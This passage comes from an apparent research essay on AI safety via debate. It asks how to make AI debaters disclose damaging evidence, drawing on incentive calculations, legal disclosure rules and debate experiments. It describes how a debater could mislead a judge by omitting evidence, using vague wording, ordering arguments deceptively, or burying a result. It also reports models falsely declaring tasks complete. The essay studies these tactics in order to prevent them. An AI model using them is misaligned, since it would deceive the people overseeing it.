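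In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the judge took a turn after the two debaters in each of three rounds and could question either one. In the consultancy version, the consultant presented its case, answered the judge's questions and then gave its final evidence.

An OpenAI team found that questions alone were not enough. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes work from late 2019 in which people debated short, confusing physics problems. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when bright, motivated judges spent about an hour and could talk to the debaters. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest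 debater asked what that meant and added another question. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions still needed an answer.

Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter use of questions, in which the judge accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks. If each check lets a false claim through at most 20% of the time, three checks let one through at most 0.8% of the time. The 20% limit has to hold whatever was said earlier in the conversation, because the model's answers can steer the judge towards easier questions. But Alice's two favourable results would pass any number of honest checks because they are true. The checks catch her omission only if one of the claims tested is that she has reported everything.

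### Cross-examining a copy of the debater

Vague wording can hide an omission even from a persistent questioner. Suppose Alice says the patch "passed the tests". If Bob disputes this, she says she meant the two tests she described. If he objects that two tests don't show the patch is safe, she says she meant all the tests. She can switch meanings because she knows which objection she is answering.

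Barnes and colleagues saw the same trick in the iceberg debates, where "the iceberg" sometimes included a bubble of air and sometimes meant only the ice, so they let a debater question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy has no record of what has happened since. Bob attacks the conclusion if the copy answers that "the tests" means two tests, and the claim if it answers that the phrase means every test. If several copies disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction. Questions and answers are limited to 200 characters each, and the questioner can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to quote. The judge spends no time on these exchanges until somebody quotes one.

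Bob can use this rule even when he only suspects a failed test exists. Suppose each copy of Alice independently has a 10% chance of admitting the failure when asked. With ten copies, Bob gets at least one admission 65% of the time. If the chance is only 1%, he gets one less than 10% of the time. Cross-examination therefore works best on a debater that conceals evidence inconsistently. The copies can easily all answer "no", and Bob then needs the log to prove that answer false.

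Letting the questioner pick the answer also disadvantages honest debaters. If an honest copy misreads the question 5% of the time, ten attempts produce at least one wrong answer 40% of the time. Showing the judge all ten answers would reveal that the other nine agree.

A formal argument for the rule replaces the judge with a fast algorithm. With such a judge, ordinary debate can settle the problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Barnes and colleagues argue that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. But the argument assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, because they are copies of each other, so it doesn't cover a case where only Alice has seen a test log.

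One commenter doubted that the assumption holds even when both debaters see the same material, because two copies with different puzzles to solve would each work on their own and learn little about the other's. Someone replied, suggesting that one model produce both sides so that they share internal computations as well as weights, but considered this a detail for now, less important than whether anything in this direction would work.

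Under this rule, a debater needs to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, while agreeing with its other copies. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of identical players who must match their teammates without a secret signal. They suspect that the game has no stable solution, which could make training erratic. They were also concerned that they had told judges to assume at least one debater is perfectly honest. Such a judge may not reward a debater for becoming somewhat less dishonest, so a model would have no gradual path towards honesty.

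People cannot copy themselves, so the team suggested that each debater have a partner outside the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his story, Bob's partner answers the same question knowing only the earlier part of the debate. Alice's partner then tries to tell the two answers apart, and a correct guess wins the debate. A commenter pointed out that a side with less than a 50% chance of winning should always make this challenge, because a blind guess is right half the time. Any rule that rewards exposing an omission needs protection against such gambles.

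### Giving both sides the same records, in time to use them

A designer can avoid much of this questioning by giving Bob the test log before the debate starts. Zero-sum scoring then gives him a reason to report the failure. The rule covers everything in the shared records, including evidence that neither the judge nor Bob would have thought to ask about.

Letting Bob read the logs doesn't show him what Alice learned in training or worked out in private. He may also miss evidence that is in the logs. If only one line in a 10,000-line log records a failure and Bob has time to read 500 lines chosen at random, he finds it 5% of the time. Searching for the word "failed" would help if the log uses that word. Kovařík and Carey note that their framework can accommodate debaters who each see only part of the world, but their guarantees for feature debate assume that both see all of it.

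Access also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a forum post by a former competitive debater, describes research in which critic models saved their best criticism for the final turn, when nobody could answer it. American policy debate prevents this by banning new arguments in the closing speeches. In a comment on the post, the debate researcher Ethan Elasky suggested that each side set out its whole case at the start, and that later arguments respond directly to something new. In the patch example, this would force Bob to report the failure while Alice can still explain it.

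A strict ban could protect an omission, though. If Bob finds the failed test just before his last speech, he cannot mention it. Elasky's exception would cover this if the judge counted newly discovered evidence as a new development. He also describes "recursion payments", where a debater gives up some of its reward for another round, which Alice could use to answer late evidence. Elasky notes that requiring complete opening cases also gives up much of debate's theoretical reach, because debate is partly meant to settle questions whose full argument is too long to write out.

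### Paying for whatever changes the judge's mind

The rules so far try to get evidence out of somebody who would rather hide it. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a procedure in which nobody has a side to protect. It uses a predictor, an adversary and a human judge:

1. The predictor guesses what the judge will believe at the end.
2. The adversary writes something that moves the judge as far as possible from that guess, in either direction.
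3. The two repeat these steps until the predictor's guess stops changing.

The designer then keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. Hubinger compares the predictor to someone who sets market prices and the adversary to a trader who profits whenever a price is wrong. A stable price suggests that no remaining argument would move the judge.

Suppose an untrained predictor repeats the judge's current belief, which starts at 0.50. An adversary that optimizes only for the current step shows the failed test first, because that result alone lowers the judge's belief by 0.45, to 0.05. The two good results are then the remaining evidence that earns it the most reward, and showing them raises the judge's belief to 0.33. The judge has now seen all the evidence, including what only the adversary had. After enough rounds, the predictor should learn to predict 0.33 from the start.

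An adversary that plans ahead instead shows the good results first, which moves the judge by 0.40, and then reveals the failed test, which moves the judge by another 0.57. The total is 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the short-sighted order. The adversary therefore gains by misleading the judge before correcting the mistake, and if the procedure stops early, the judge is left at 0.90. Hubinger acknowledges a version of this problem. Katja Grace had earlier suggested rewarding a liar for every change of mind, but Christiano rejected the idea because the liar would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more rewards.

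Hubinger proposes requiring an adversary that considers only the current step, a property called myopia. He argues that many other safety proposals need some form of myopia, and that it should be easier to detect whether a model plans across steps at all than whether it plans beyond a single debate. Whether training can produce such a model is an open question.

A commenter raised a problem that resembles omission more closely. Suppose the judge needs the sum of 100 numbers. The adversary says it drew two at random, 20 and 30, so the sum should be about 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest, and the true sum is about 1,000. Hubinger replied that a later argument could expose the trick. The same commenter imagined a large number of coin flips that the judge can see only one at a time. If the predictor always knows the right total, the adversary can earn nothing, so it might do better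 by sometimes revealing nothing to keep the predictor uncertain. Hubinger considers this strategy non-myopic because it depends on how the adversary's general behaviour affects the predictor's training. The commenter still doubted that training would settle on the truth.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, extend the idea beyond yes-or-no questions and show how the timing of payment matters. In their example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One fact raises this to 40%, and a second fact provides context that lowers it to 20%. If the buyer pays immediately for improved forecasts, as measured by the natural-log score, a seller earns about 0.31 for the first fact alone and only 0.04 for both, so the seller leaves out the context.

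Their remedy is to wait until all the information is in and then reward each contributor for what it added. Several copies of a model contribute in turn. If the first copy gives only the first fact, a second copy can supply the context. The first contribution made the forecast worse when judged against the final 20%, so the first copy's reward is about −0.05, while the second copy's is 0.09. A first copy that gives both facts gets 0.04. The first copy now gets a higher reward for disclosing both facts than for disclosing only the first, provided that a later copy knows the rest and would be rewarded for adding it.

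This scheme fails when rebuttals cost too much to answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of a true and useful fact that somebody can rebut at little cost with a misleading one, while the reply needed to defend it costs 100. Nobody reveals the useful fact, because defending it would cost more than it earns. The scheme also can't fix the number of contributors, because a fixed group could collude to raise its total payment.

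There is little practical evidence. Holmes built a toy version for a 2024 course project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*. It showed that open-weight models could play the roles but left out the training step that the incentives depend on. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the idea to groups of language models that trade on a shared probability as they add evidence.

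### Making completeness the disputed question

After the main debate, the judge could open a second debate on whether either debater knows a fact that is missing from the transcript and would change the verdict. Alice answers no and Bob answers yes. Alice can then no longer leave out the third test without denying that it exists, so her omission becomes a false statement.

Bob has a much lighter burden of proof than Alice. Her answer is a claim about every fact she knows, so no list of results can prove it, but one counterexample can refute it. If Bob produces the log of the failed test, the judge adds it to the evidence, sees the probability fall from 0.90 to 0.33 and rules against Alice. The judge doesn't have to estimate how much evidence exists or compare her account with an ideal one. Exposing an omission takes only one statement, whereas the honest side in the debate about ten safety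 checks lost because it needed ten to prove its case.

The question must define what counts as changing the verdict. If the judge's probability has to cross 0.50, Alice can hide evidence that would lower it from 0.90 to 0.60. If any change counts, Bob can win with trivia. Requiring a minimum change, say 0.10, avoids both problems but lets Alice leave out many small facts. Suppose she omits 20 results, each of which divides the odds by 1.2. Each alone would lower the probability by only about 0.02, but together they would lower it from 0.90 to 0.19. Bob should therefore be allowed to combine several facts into one counterexample, though he would need more room to present them.

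A counterexample can itself omit relevant evidence. Bob might reveal that a security scanner flagged the patch without mentioning that the scanner was faulty that day. The alert would change the verdict until Alice pointed out the fault. She should therefore have a chance to reply, and the counterexample should count only if the verdict still changes after her reply.

This works only if the opponent knows the missing fact. If Bob has never heard of the third test, his answer is correct but he cannot prove it, and Alice wins the second debate as well. The judge may then trust her more than before. Suppose half the debaters in her position are hiding something, and nobody produces a false counterexample. If Bob usually finds 90% of omissions but reports none in this debate, the chance that Alice is hiding something falls from 50% to 9%. If he usually finds only 10%, it falls to 47%, so his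 silence should reassure the judge very little. A judge who doesn't know how good Bob is at searching can't tell which estimate applies.

The rules could let Alice supply the counterexample herself and reward her for it. If the reward exceeded 0.57, she would reveal the failed test. But she would also gain by leaving the test out of the main debate and collecting the reward in the second one. Giving her the same reward for disclosing it in her first statement would remove her reason to wait.

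Kovařík and Carey suggested a broader version, a meta-debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly. They offered it as one response to stalling, manipulation, collusion and selective evidence, but warned that the meta-debate could sometimes be harder to judge than the original question. To decide whether Alice was fair, the judge has to work out what she knew, whether she saw that it mattered and whether she had space to mention it. A judge who can't read the code may find those questions no easier to answer than whether the patch is good.

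Keeping the penalty separate from the verdict, as a thoroughness deduction does, reduces the difficulty because what Alice knew then affects only the penalty. Kovařík and Carey also mention testing a debate by how well it prepares a person for an exam on the subject. A judge who can't say how the patch did on its third test would fail such an exam, but the exam's writer would have to know about the third test.

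### Disclosure duties in court

Courts have long dealt with advocates who know more than the judge and want to win. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors had withheld a statement in which Brady's companion admitted to the killing for which both men faced the death penalty. The US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process, even if they act in good faith, when they withhold requested evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment. Later decisions removed the need for a request and extended the duty to disclose to evidence that only the police know about.

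*United States v. Bagley* (1985) defined material evidence as evidence with a reasonable probability of changing the result. This test is close to the completeness question, except that the prosecutor first answers it in private. A prosecutor convinced of the defendant's guilt may sincerely think a contrary witness would change nothing, and the defence cannot easily object because it doesn't know the witness exists. Alice would have the same latitude if a rule required her to disclose only what she considered important. A rule requiring her to disclose every test result would leave her less to decide.

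For lawyers in general, the duty to disclose depends on whether the other side is present. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which US states base their own rules, requires a lawyer to tell the court about controlling legal authority they know to be directly adverse to the client if the other side hasn't cited it. Legal authority is public, so the opponent or the judge may well find it anyway. The rule imposes no similar general duty to volunteer damaging facts in a contested case, where the opponent is responsible for finding them.

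The duty to disclose is wider in an ex parte hearing, such as an urgent request for a restraining order, where the judge hears only one side. Rule 3.3 then requires the lawyer to disclose all the material facts they know that the judge needs for an informed decision, including adverse ones. In consultancy, too, nobody else present has a reason to supply the facts that the advocate leaves out. If AI designers followed the courts, a consultant would have to disclose more than a debater, because its omissions are less likely to come out. But the duty is also hardest to enforce when there is no opponent present, because it relies on the lawyer's conscience and the risk of later discovery.

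Courts can also hold missing evidence against the party who withheld or destroyed it. This adverse inference is similar to how a sceptical judge would treat a debater's silence, but courts don't draw it every time evidence is missing. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. The court has to establish that the records existed and that the party was responsible for the loss, which an AI judge often couldn't do.

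Nobody knows how often lawyers breach these duties, because successful breaches go undetected. Gross, Possley and colleagues (2020), in *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent*, examined 2,400 exonerations in the United States and found that officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defendant in 44% of them. Concealed evidence is one of the things that leads to an exoneration, so this figure is not the rate of concealment in ordinary prosecutions. Still, a constitutional duty backed by professional penalties failed to prevent concealment in about a thousand of these cases.

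### Experiments on court procedure

In adversarial legal procedures the parties do most of the questioning, and in inquisitorial ones the judge does. In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) had people act out disputes in which one party knew a damaging fact. The inquisitorial procedure brought the fact out more often when the other party had no information about it, while the adversarial procedure did so more often when the other party had a related clue.

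The result fits the third-test example. If Bob has seen a gap in the numbering of the test reports, he knows what to ask, and his reward gives him a reason to keep asking. If he has seen nothing, he has no better idea what to ask than the judge does. A designer who can't give Bob all of Alice's records may still gain a lot by giving him an index of them.

In *Nothing But the Truth?* (2008), Boudreau and McCubbins had participants answer questions after hearing from two experts who knew the right answer but had opposing interests. Competition alone produced enough truthful statements to improve the participants' decisions, contrary to the prediction from game theory. Decisions improved further when the experts faced a penalty for lying, when their statements might be verified, or when they could exchange reasons.

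A 2009 follow-up, *Competition in the Courtroom*, found that competition alone did not bring less sophisticated participants up to the level of the others, but adding penalties or verification did. This is encouraging for weak judges, but both measures act on false statements, and Alice makes none when she reports only the two passes. They would apply to her omission only if the rules required her to declare that she had reported every result.

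## Disclosure from debaters who are instructed but not trained

Most debate experiments use models as their developers released them. The experimenter can't change Alice's weights, so a rule or a score can affect her only as text in a prompt. The experimenter can use the prompt to tell her how the judge will score her, or to ask her to list the evidence against her side. The experimenter can also pick one of several drafts she writes, or send a draft back with criticism.

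### Telling a debater how it is scored

The calculations so far assume that Alice compares 0.90 with 0.33 and picks the larger number. A model told that thoroughness makes up 36% of its score may do the same, or it may take the word "thoroughness" as a request and report the failed test whatever the percentage. A designer might welcome that, but the disclosure would then depend on the wording of the instructions, and the weight calculated earlier would not predict it.

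Models adapt to what a prompt says about their audience. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) established four models' own views on 145 moral and opinion questions by asking each model repeatedly and in different words. They then asked the models to choose sides. The models often chose to defend the judge's view when the prompt described a judge inclined towards the opposite view to their own, but they rarely abandoned their own view when the prompt didn't describe the judge.

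This is a problem for the rule that lets debaters choose their answers. The rule gives Alice a reason to call the patch unsafe and reveal the failed test, but she may defend the patch anyway if she reads in the prompt that the judge trusts the software team. The questions had no correct answers, so the study did not measure accuracy or disclosure.

Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, tested how much one added sentence changes a model's behavior, though in a text-adventure game rather than a debate. The model, GLM-5.2, had a limited budget to search a network of sites for a target site and its token. It could stop at any time and declare the quest complete, unreachable or incomplete. The game's software scored each declaration against the true state of the game. Because a real success ended the game automatically, every declaration of completion was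 false.

According to the added sentence, only a move naming the right site with its token completes the quest, and declaring completion achieves nothing. On the same six solvable quests, false verdicts fell from 18 of 59 games to 0 of 58. Most of the 18 were false claims that the quest was complete, and the rest were false claims that it was unreachable.

| | Criterion not stated | Criterion stated |
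|---|---|---|
| Games that ended with a verdict | 43 of 59 | 10 of 58 |
| False verdicts | 18 | 0 |
| Games in which the player tried the winning move | 4 of 59 | 42 of 58 |

Much of the improvement came from the player giving fewer verdicts. It spent its budget trying combinations of site and token instead, although it never found the right one. The ten verdicts it did give were all acceptable. If 42% of verdicts had still been false, the chance of ten acceptable verdicts in a row would have been below 1%, treating the games as independent. The sentence therefore seems to have made the verdicts more reliable as well as rarer, unless the ten games happened to be easy.

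The sentence also supplied information by correcting a belief the player may have had, that declaring completion was a way to finish the quest. Alice, by contrast, already understands what the failed test means and how it would hurt her, so a stated criterion could work only by changing what she chooses to do with that knowledge. Bronder studied one player in one invented world and does not claim that effects of this size would appear elsewhere.

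Changing the list of permitted verdicts also made a large difference. When the player could declare only "complete" or "unreachable", it declared one of them in 38 of 40 games. After Bronder added "incomplete", the player made one of the two stronger claims in only 7 of 40 games on the same quests, and chose the new verdict in 28. The two versions ran at different times, and the software could never mark "incomplete" as wrong, so the player may have just taken the safe option. Still, a debate prompt that asks only for the best case for the patch gives Alice no obvious place to put the failed test, and a required heading for contrary evidence would provide one.

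### Asking for the evidence against its own side

If Alice has to publish a list of evidence against the patch, an honest list reduces her reward by 0.57. She can instead list minor flaws, such as spelling mistakes and a slow installer, as she could under a thoroughness score. A model that simply follows the prompt will still list the failed test, but one trying to win probably won't.

The experimenter can avoid this conflict by asking for the evidence on both sides before assigning a side. One copy of the model reads all three test results and lists what counts for and against the patch. It hasn't been told to defend the patch, so the prompt gives it no reason to leave out the failed test. The experimenter then gives a second copy the same results, assigns it to defend the patch, and includes the usual instruction to persuade the judge.

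The list also helps a sceptical judge. If a copy with the same records listed the third result, Alice's silence about it is much less likely to be innocent. A scorer could compare the list with the transcript and deduct points for anything important Alice left out.

The two copies may notice different things, so the debating copy may not have thought of every item on the list. The list will also miss evidence that neither copy recognises as damaging. If the list is short enough for the judge to read, the judge may as well have it from the start, which leaves the debaters to argue about what the evidence means.

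### Picking the most persuasive draft

In the earlier best-of-N example, one draft in five omitted the failed test, and a scorer that preferred omissions picked such a draft 97% of the time from a set of 16 and 59% of the time from a set of 4. A scorer that preferred persuasive drafts would pick them just as often, because drafts without the failed test leave a face-value judge at 0.90 and the others leave it at 0.33.

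The same selection also helps Bob expose Alice. Suppose he has the test log, but only three in ten of his drafts mention the failure. If a scorer looks through 16 drafts for the one that most damages Alice's case, there is a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁶) that at least one mentions the failure. In consultancy, and in debates where Bob has never seen the log, selection makes Alice less candid without helping an opponent expose her.

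Khan and colleagues found a difference in accuracy that fits this account. They had models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read, and varied how persuasive the debaters were by selecting among drafts. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. With the strongest selection, human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, and model judges in 76% and 54%. When judges saw only the question and the two answers, humans were right 60% of the time and models 48%.

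Khan and colleagues suggest a different reason for the decline in consultancy. The models' earlier training may have already made them good at defending correct answers, so selection could improve their defence of wrong ones more, perhaps through deception, which could include omission. Khan and colleagues counted verdicts but not the passages that debaters left out, so their experiment can't distinguish between the explanations.

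### Adding thoroughness to the selection score

A designer could also have the scorer rate drafts for thoroughness. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the model that picked the drafts had no access to the story, so it couldn't have known what a draft left out. A thoroughness rating from such a scorer would measure only how complete a draft looks.

Suppose persuasion and thoroughness each count for half of the selection score, and Alice has written three kinds of draft. A scorer that can't see the test log gives each of them 0.9 for thoroughness, because they all look complete. A scorer that has the log gives 1 to drafts that mention the failed test and 0 to the rest. The judge notices a half-sentence mention of the failed test half the time.

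| Draft | Judge's average belief | Selection score without the log | Selection score with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the failed test, admits trivial faults | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Mentions the failed test in half a sentence | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Reports the failed test clearly | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Without the log, the scorer picks a draft that omits the evidence, and with the log it picks one that buries the evidence, so a draft that reports it clearly loses either way. An instructed model might never bury the evidence deliberately, but if one draft in sixteen happens to do so, a scorer with the log will pick that draft.

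Reading the drafts side by side would help a scorer that has no log. If only a tenth of Alice's drafts mention the third test, a set of 16 has an 81% chance of containing at least one mention. The scorer learns from that draft that the test exists and can then mark down the drafts that omit it. A judge who reads only one finished statement cannot make this comparison. The method fails if Alice consistently omits the test, and the scorer would have to check any reported failure against the log in case the draft invented it.

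### Revising a draft after criticism

Khan and colleagues also had another model write several critiques of a debater's draft. A scorer chose the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the draft in response. Debaters that revised this way were less persuasive than those using best-of-N. Khan and colleagues concluded that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument.

The critic's task would determine whether revision adds or removes the failed test. A critic asked to make the draft more convincing should advise Alice to drop the test. A critic asked to look for gaps should advise her to include it, if the log shows that she ran it. Without the log, the critic can at most ask whether there were other tests. Alice may also ignore the advice, so the experimenter would have to reject revisions that still omit the result.

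### Debaters who concede without being asked

Models sometimes give up a false position that the prompt tells them to defend. In one small experiment with models that are now several generations old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 50 questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. Half were yes-or-no questions based on Wikipedia articles and half were exam questions in mathematics, physics, philosophy and law. The models debated each question twice so that each model argued for both answers.

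In several of the mathematics and physics debates, the debaters changed their assigned answers partway through, sometimes to answers other than the two being debated. Some debaters with the wrong answer admitted the mistake and proposed working out the right one together. In one debate, Claude acknowledged in a note to the human evaluator that it had been instructed to keep its position, but wrote that as a mathematician it had to admit when an argument was definitely wrong.

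The prompts for the exam questions told the models to act as experts in the subject, which may have encouraged these concessions. The experimenter reported examples but no count, and did not run the same debates without the expert role.

A debater can make such a concession without disclosing anything new. In the mathematics debates, the opponent could show that the argument was wrong. Bob, however, can't fault Alice's argument from two good results unless he knows about the third. A model that refuses to defend a false calculation might still present two true results and omit the failed test, so these concessions are only weak evidence that it would volunteer that test.

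Experimenters also have a practical reason to discourage concessions, since the judge has little to compare when both sides agree. In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its assigned view, because they expected that models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge on the same position in different words. This requirement is sensible for a study of how judges respond to disagreement, but it may also suppress admissions that the same models would have made under a looser prompt. If so, the requirement would partly explain a lack of candour in such debates.

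In a 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, all four models were more persuasive in simultaneous debates when the assigned view matched their own. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence and give more examples.

GPT-5-chat's own opinions may have affected those ratings. If the pattern is real, though, it is a further problem for a thoroughness score, because rewarding the amount of evidence cited could favour the debater who believes its case less. The extra evidence all supports the side that debater has to defend.

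### What the earlier experiments counted

Most debate experiments count correct verdicts, which is a poor measure of disclosure. If Alice hides the failed test, the judge can still reach the right verdict because Bob reported it. The judge can also make a mistake after both debaters have disclosed everything.

Michael and colleagues came closest to measuring omission, because they looked for the causes of wrong verdicts. Their human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Obscured evidence was behind about half of the consultancy errors. Similarly, in 46% of the debates that misled the judge, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

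Those debaters could read the whole story and were competing on a leaderboard, and most belonged to a university debating team. Even under these favourable conditions, the exposure probability is evidently below 1. But the percentages cover only the debates that went wrong. To estimate how often debaters hide evidence, or how often opponents expose it, someone would also have to examine the debates that went well.

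Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when they replaced the debaters with GPT-4. They thought this might be because the model was not yet skilled enough at deceiving a judge or exposing an opponent, or because they had not worked hard enough on its prompt.

Khan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they read the cases that their human judges got wrong. In debates, the usual problem was a weak argument for the right answer, often because the debater had chosen poor quotations. In consultancies, the judge usually failed to draw out key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy. This is discouraging for rules that rely on the judge's questions, although the judges may have had little left to ask because the opposing debater had also read the story.

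Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic, and found smaller advantages for debate over consultancy. When the arguing model chose its own answer, an opponent helped mainly if that answer was wrong. In those cases the model probably believed its answer, so the opponent was correcting a mistake rather than exposing evidence the model was hiding.

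### A critic's first message

The May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues has the same limit, but it shows in detail what happens once an opponent points out a flaw to the judge. A proposer solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker judge, who could see the problem and the solution throughout, decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

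The table shows the critic's effect on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't raise its score by approving everything. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
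|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the three successful pairings, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. Neither condition held in those two pairings, so we can't tell from the five pairings which one matters more.

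Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a success and a failure in *When does debate help a weak judge?* In the success, the task asked for a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, and the solution accepted some totals that no tree can reach. The critic gave the true minimum, which is 5 for a tree with three nodes. The judge worked through an example that asked for a total of 3, saw that it was impossible and rejected the solution. In the failure, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case. The code contained no such case, but the judge confidently approved the program.

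The second case shows that an opponent can reveal damaging evidence and still fail to change the verdict. The formulas for Alice's reward assume that, on exposure, the judge learns of the failed test and his confidence drops to 0.33. If Bob reports the failure and the judge dismisses it, Alice still earns close to 0.90. So q is the chance that Bob reports the failure multiplied by the chance that the judge believes him. If Bob always reports it but the judge believes him only half the time, q is 0.5.

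Almost all of the critic's benefit came from its first message. When the experimenters removed the later speeches, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. A designer who wants damaging evidence from an untrained opponent may therefore need only one independent critique, which takes much less computation than a full debate. But these judges could check objections against the code. If Bob reports a security alert and only Alice knows that the scanner was faulty, the judge needs her reply.

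The study also gives a reason not to solve the problem by telling the judge to be suspicious. For one code pairing, the first version of the judge's prompt encouraged scepticism, and Elasky and colleagues found that this made the judge reject many more correct solutions without catching many more wrong ones. A simpler prompt improved the judge's performance when it had no critic, and the critic's advantage shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

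### When checking a few facts makes the judge worse

In the code experiments, the judge had everything it needed to check an objection. A separate 2026 experiment limited how much the judge could check. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three fictional worlds, and both could read a page-long description of the world in question. The judge could not read the description, but it could ask another model whether the text supported particular claims from the debate. That model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

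| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | (not tested) |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which comes from 39. A few checks made both judges worse. The larger judge often asked about a claim by the honest debater that was right in substance but included a detail missing from the text. In one case, according to the text, a party had paid a penalty, and the judge asked whether it had paid "without dispute". The answer was no, and the judge turned against the honest debater. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion.

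A debater who omits evidence could benefit from the smaller judge's mistake. If the judge checks Alice's two good results, both are confirmed, and the judge may trust her more even though the checks didn't cover what she left out. The judge in this experiment could ask only about claims a debater had made, not about what was missing.

The low error rate without checks is not very reassuring, because both debaters had the full description and so neither had private evidence. The experimenter also did not report how often the judge would have picked the right answer from the wording alone, and in the published example only the right answer contains precise figures.

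### Human judges and model judges

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges on the same kind of debate. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 claims about obscure technologies, in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

Debate raised human accuracy by about 16 points, as reported earlier. Consultancy did not raise it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The results for model judges varied widely. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read the debates. When the prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the topic, it chose the right answer 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after, even though one of the two debaters was arguing for the truth.

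These figures can't show whether the debaters were candid. The debaters worked from their own knowledge rather than a shared document, so nobody can list the information each one had and check it against what it told the judge. These debates are closer to real uses of debate than the story experiments are, but omissions in them are much harder to count.

### An experiment that would count disclosures

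None of the debate experiments described above gave a debater a damaging fact and counted how often the debater revealed it. The patch example could be turned into such a test. The experimenter would give Alice a log with two passes and a failure, tell her to defend the patch, and record whether she mentions the failure before anyone else does.

The experimenter should vary the weight on thoroughness and the chance that Bob has the log from debate to debate. To control that chance exactly, the experimenter can decide at random whether Bob receives the log, have him always report a failure he sees, and tell Alice the odds. Alice gets full marks for thoroughness unless Bob reports a failure that she left out. If she acts on her expected score, the weights calculated earlier predict whether she will disclose the failure.

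| Weight on thoroughness | Bob has the log 90% of the time | 50% of the time | 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hides | hides | hides |
| 0.2 | discloses | hides | hides |
| 0.5 | discloses | discloses | hides |

For example, at a weight of 0.5 and a 10% chance that Bob has the log, hiding the failure earns her 0.87 on average and disclosing it earns 0.67. This is because, if she hides it, nine times in ten Bob doesn't have the log and she still gets full marks for thoroughness.

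If she discloses about equally often in every cell of the two lower rows, she is probably responding to the word "thoroughness" rather than to the odds. That result would still be useful, but it would be weak evidence of how she would behave after training on the score. Distinguishing a disclosure rate of 20% from one of 40% takes about 80 debates per cell by the usual statistical standards, or 720 for the whole table.

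The experiment also needs a condition in which Alice has no side and just summarises the log. If she leaves out the failure there too, she overlooked it or thought it unimportant, and her silence in the debates isn't evidence of concealment. After each debate, the experimenter could ask a copy of her what the third test showed, to check that she could find the result in the log. Versions with a milder failure would show whether she admits small problems and hides large ones, as we would expect from her incentives.

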